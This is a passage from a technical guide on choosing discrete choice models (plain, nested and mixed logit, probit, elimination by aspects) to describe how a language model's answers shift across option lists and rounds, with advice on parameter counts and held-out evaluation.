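Both sums leave out aspects that every answer on the list has. In the running example, suppose that B's weight of 5 is made up of 4 for its meaning and 1 for its wording. Adding a clone with the same meaning and its own wording, also of weight 1, brings the total weight to 11. A's probability falls from 0.30 to 0.27, whereas under IIA it would fall to 0.20. Each wording of B has a probability of (1 + 4 × 0.5) / 11, also 0.27.

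Elimination by aspects obeys regularity, because drawing all the aspects in advance would fix a complete ranking of the answers, and a new answer can't move an old one up that ranking. Without restrictions, the model needs a weight for every group of answers that might share an aspect, which comes to 2ⁿ − 3 parameters for n answers once the scale is fixed. It is therefore practical only when the modeller can name the aspects in advance.

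Multinomial probit replaces Gumbel noise with normal noise that can have any pattern of correlation:

total for answer j = V_j + ε_j, where the ε's are jointly normal with covariance matrix Σ

P(j) = probability that answer j has the highest total

Multinomial probit can represent overlapping similarities among options without sorting them into groups, but its choice probabilities have no closed formula, so software has to approximate them. Only differences in noise between options affect the choice, and one variance is fixed to set the scale. With n options, that leaves n(n − 1)/2 − 1 parameters for the noise, in addition to the n − 1 utilities.

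The table gives the number of parameters for one row of the transition matrix, without peers:

| Model | Always obeys regularity | Four answers | Ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logit | Yes | 3 | 9 |
| Nested logit, one λ up to 1 | Yes | 4 | 10 |
| Mixed logit, independent normal utilities | Yes | 6 | 18 |
| Multinomial probit | Yes | 8 | 53 |
| Elimination by aspects | Yes | 13 | 1,021 |
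| Linear context logit, two features | No | 6 | 6 |
| Pairwise context terms | No | 11 | 89 |
| Universal logit | No | 17 | 4,097 |

Fitting every row separately multiplies these numbers by the number of current answers. It is usually better to share the context terms across rows and let only the bonus for the current answer differ.

### A selection procedure

A modeller can work through the possible faults in this order:

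1. Remove the effects of order, letters and temperature, and repeat identical prompts to measure the noise.
2. Run the regularity check with the current answer, the earlier reply and the peers' messages held fixed.
3. If regularity holds, see whether a new answer takes probability mainly from a recognisable group.
4. Compare the shifts within questions with those in the pooled data.
5. Fit the models that remain and compare their predictions on data that the fitting didn't use.

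The order matters because an order effect can look like a violation of regularity, and a violation can look like an odd nesting pattern with λ above 1. These are the most likely starting points:

| What the data show | Model to try |
|---|---|
| Odds stop shifting after correcting for order and temperature | Plain logit with those corrections |
| The list is fixed, but peers affect some answers more than others | Plain logit with separate peer coefficients |
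| A new answer takes probability mainly from one group, and odds within the group stay the same | Nested logit |
| An answer has close neighbours on two sides | Cross-nested logit or probit |
| Odds shift in the pooled data but not within questions | Mixed logit |
| An existing answer's probability rises | Pairwise terms or linear context logit |
| Options that attract almost no answers shift the odds | Context terms, starting with list length |
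| Earlier answers still matter within a question | A bonus for the initial answer, or a longer memory |

Several symptoms can occur together. Mixed logit with a few context terms is possible, for instance, but each addition should improve the held-out predictions.

### Comparing models on held-out data

The held-out data should match the intended use. Holding out whole questions tests whether the model works on new questions, and holding out whole option lists tests whether it captures the effect of the list. For forecasts over several rounds, the modeller should start from the first answers, run the model forward without correcting it, and compare the predicted and observed shares of each answer.

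Log loss, which is minus the average log-likelihood per held-out transition, is a good measure for single steps, but a model with only slightly worse log loss can still get the long-run shares noticeably wrong. In the "stay or go" pattern, if plain logit matches the four-answer matrix exactly and then predicts answers for the list without C, its log loss is only 0.006 to 0.010 nats worse than the true model's. Detecting a gap of 0.006 nats would take about 2,500 independent held-out answers. But plain logit predicts a long-run share of 0.74 for A, and the true share is 0.69.

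Khan and colleagues give a good example of testing on held-out lists. They fitted Laya's accuracy on lists of up to six options and predicted it for longer ones, using

ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)) = a − c × ln(number of options − 1)

If IIA holds and all wrong options are equally attractive, c is 1. The fitted values ranged from 0.68 to 0.88, so accuracy fell more slowly as options were added than it would if c were 1. If accuracy is 95% with two options, the formula predicts 63% with twelve options when c is 1 and 76% when c is 0.75. On lists of seven to twelve options, the formula's average error was 0.6 percentage points with c fitted and 3.1 with c fixed at 1. On lists of 16 to 24, the errors were 1.2 and 7.3 points.

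They also applied c from one set of labels to another set, where they measured only two-option accuracy. The average error was at most 0.7 points. But on a mixed set of 35 labels, the formula fitted to short lists was off by 5 to 11 points on lists of more than twelve. A model that extrapolates well on one set of questions can therefore fail on another.

### When plain logit is good enough

If the option list never changes, a failure of IIA does not directly affect the forecasts. Plain logit then needs only enough terms to match the transitions under the conditions of interest, such as different numbers of agreeing peers. Forecasts over several rounds also require a check for lasting differences between questions.

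Plain logit's error is also smaller in a short forecast. In the "stay or go" example without C, its forecast of A's share is only about four points too low after one round starting from B. That may be accurate enough to decide whether another round is worthwhile, but not to choose between two prompts whose effects differ by three points.

Finally, the failure may have little effect on the quantity of interest. For instance, Laya's choices between pairs predicted its accuracy on full lists well, but not the probability of the right answer. Plain logit could be acceptable there for estimating overall accuracy, but not for a rule that acts whenever a probability exceeds 0.8. It helps to set the largest acceptable error in the quantity of interest before fitting a model, and to keep plain logit if its held-out error stays below that limit.
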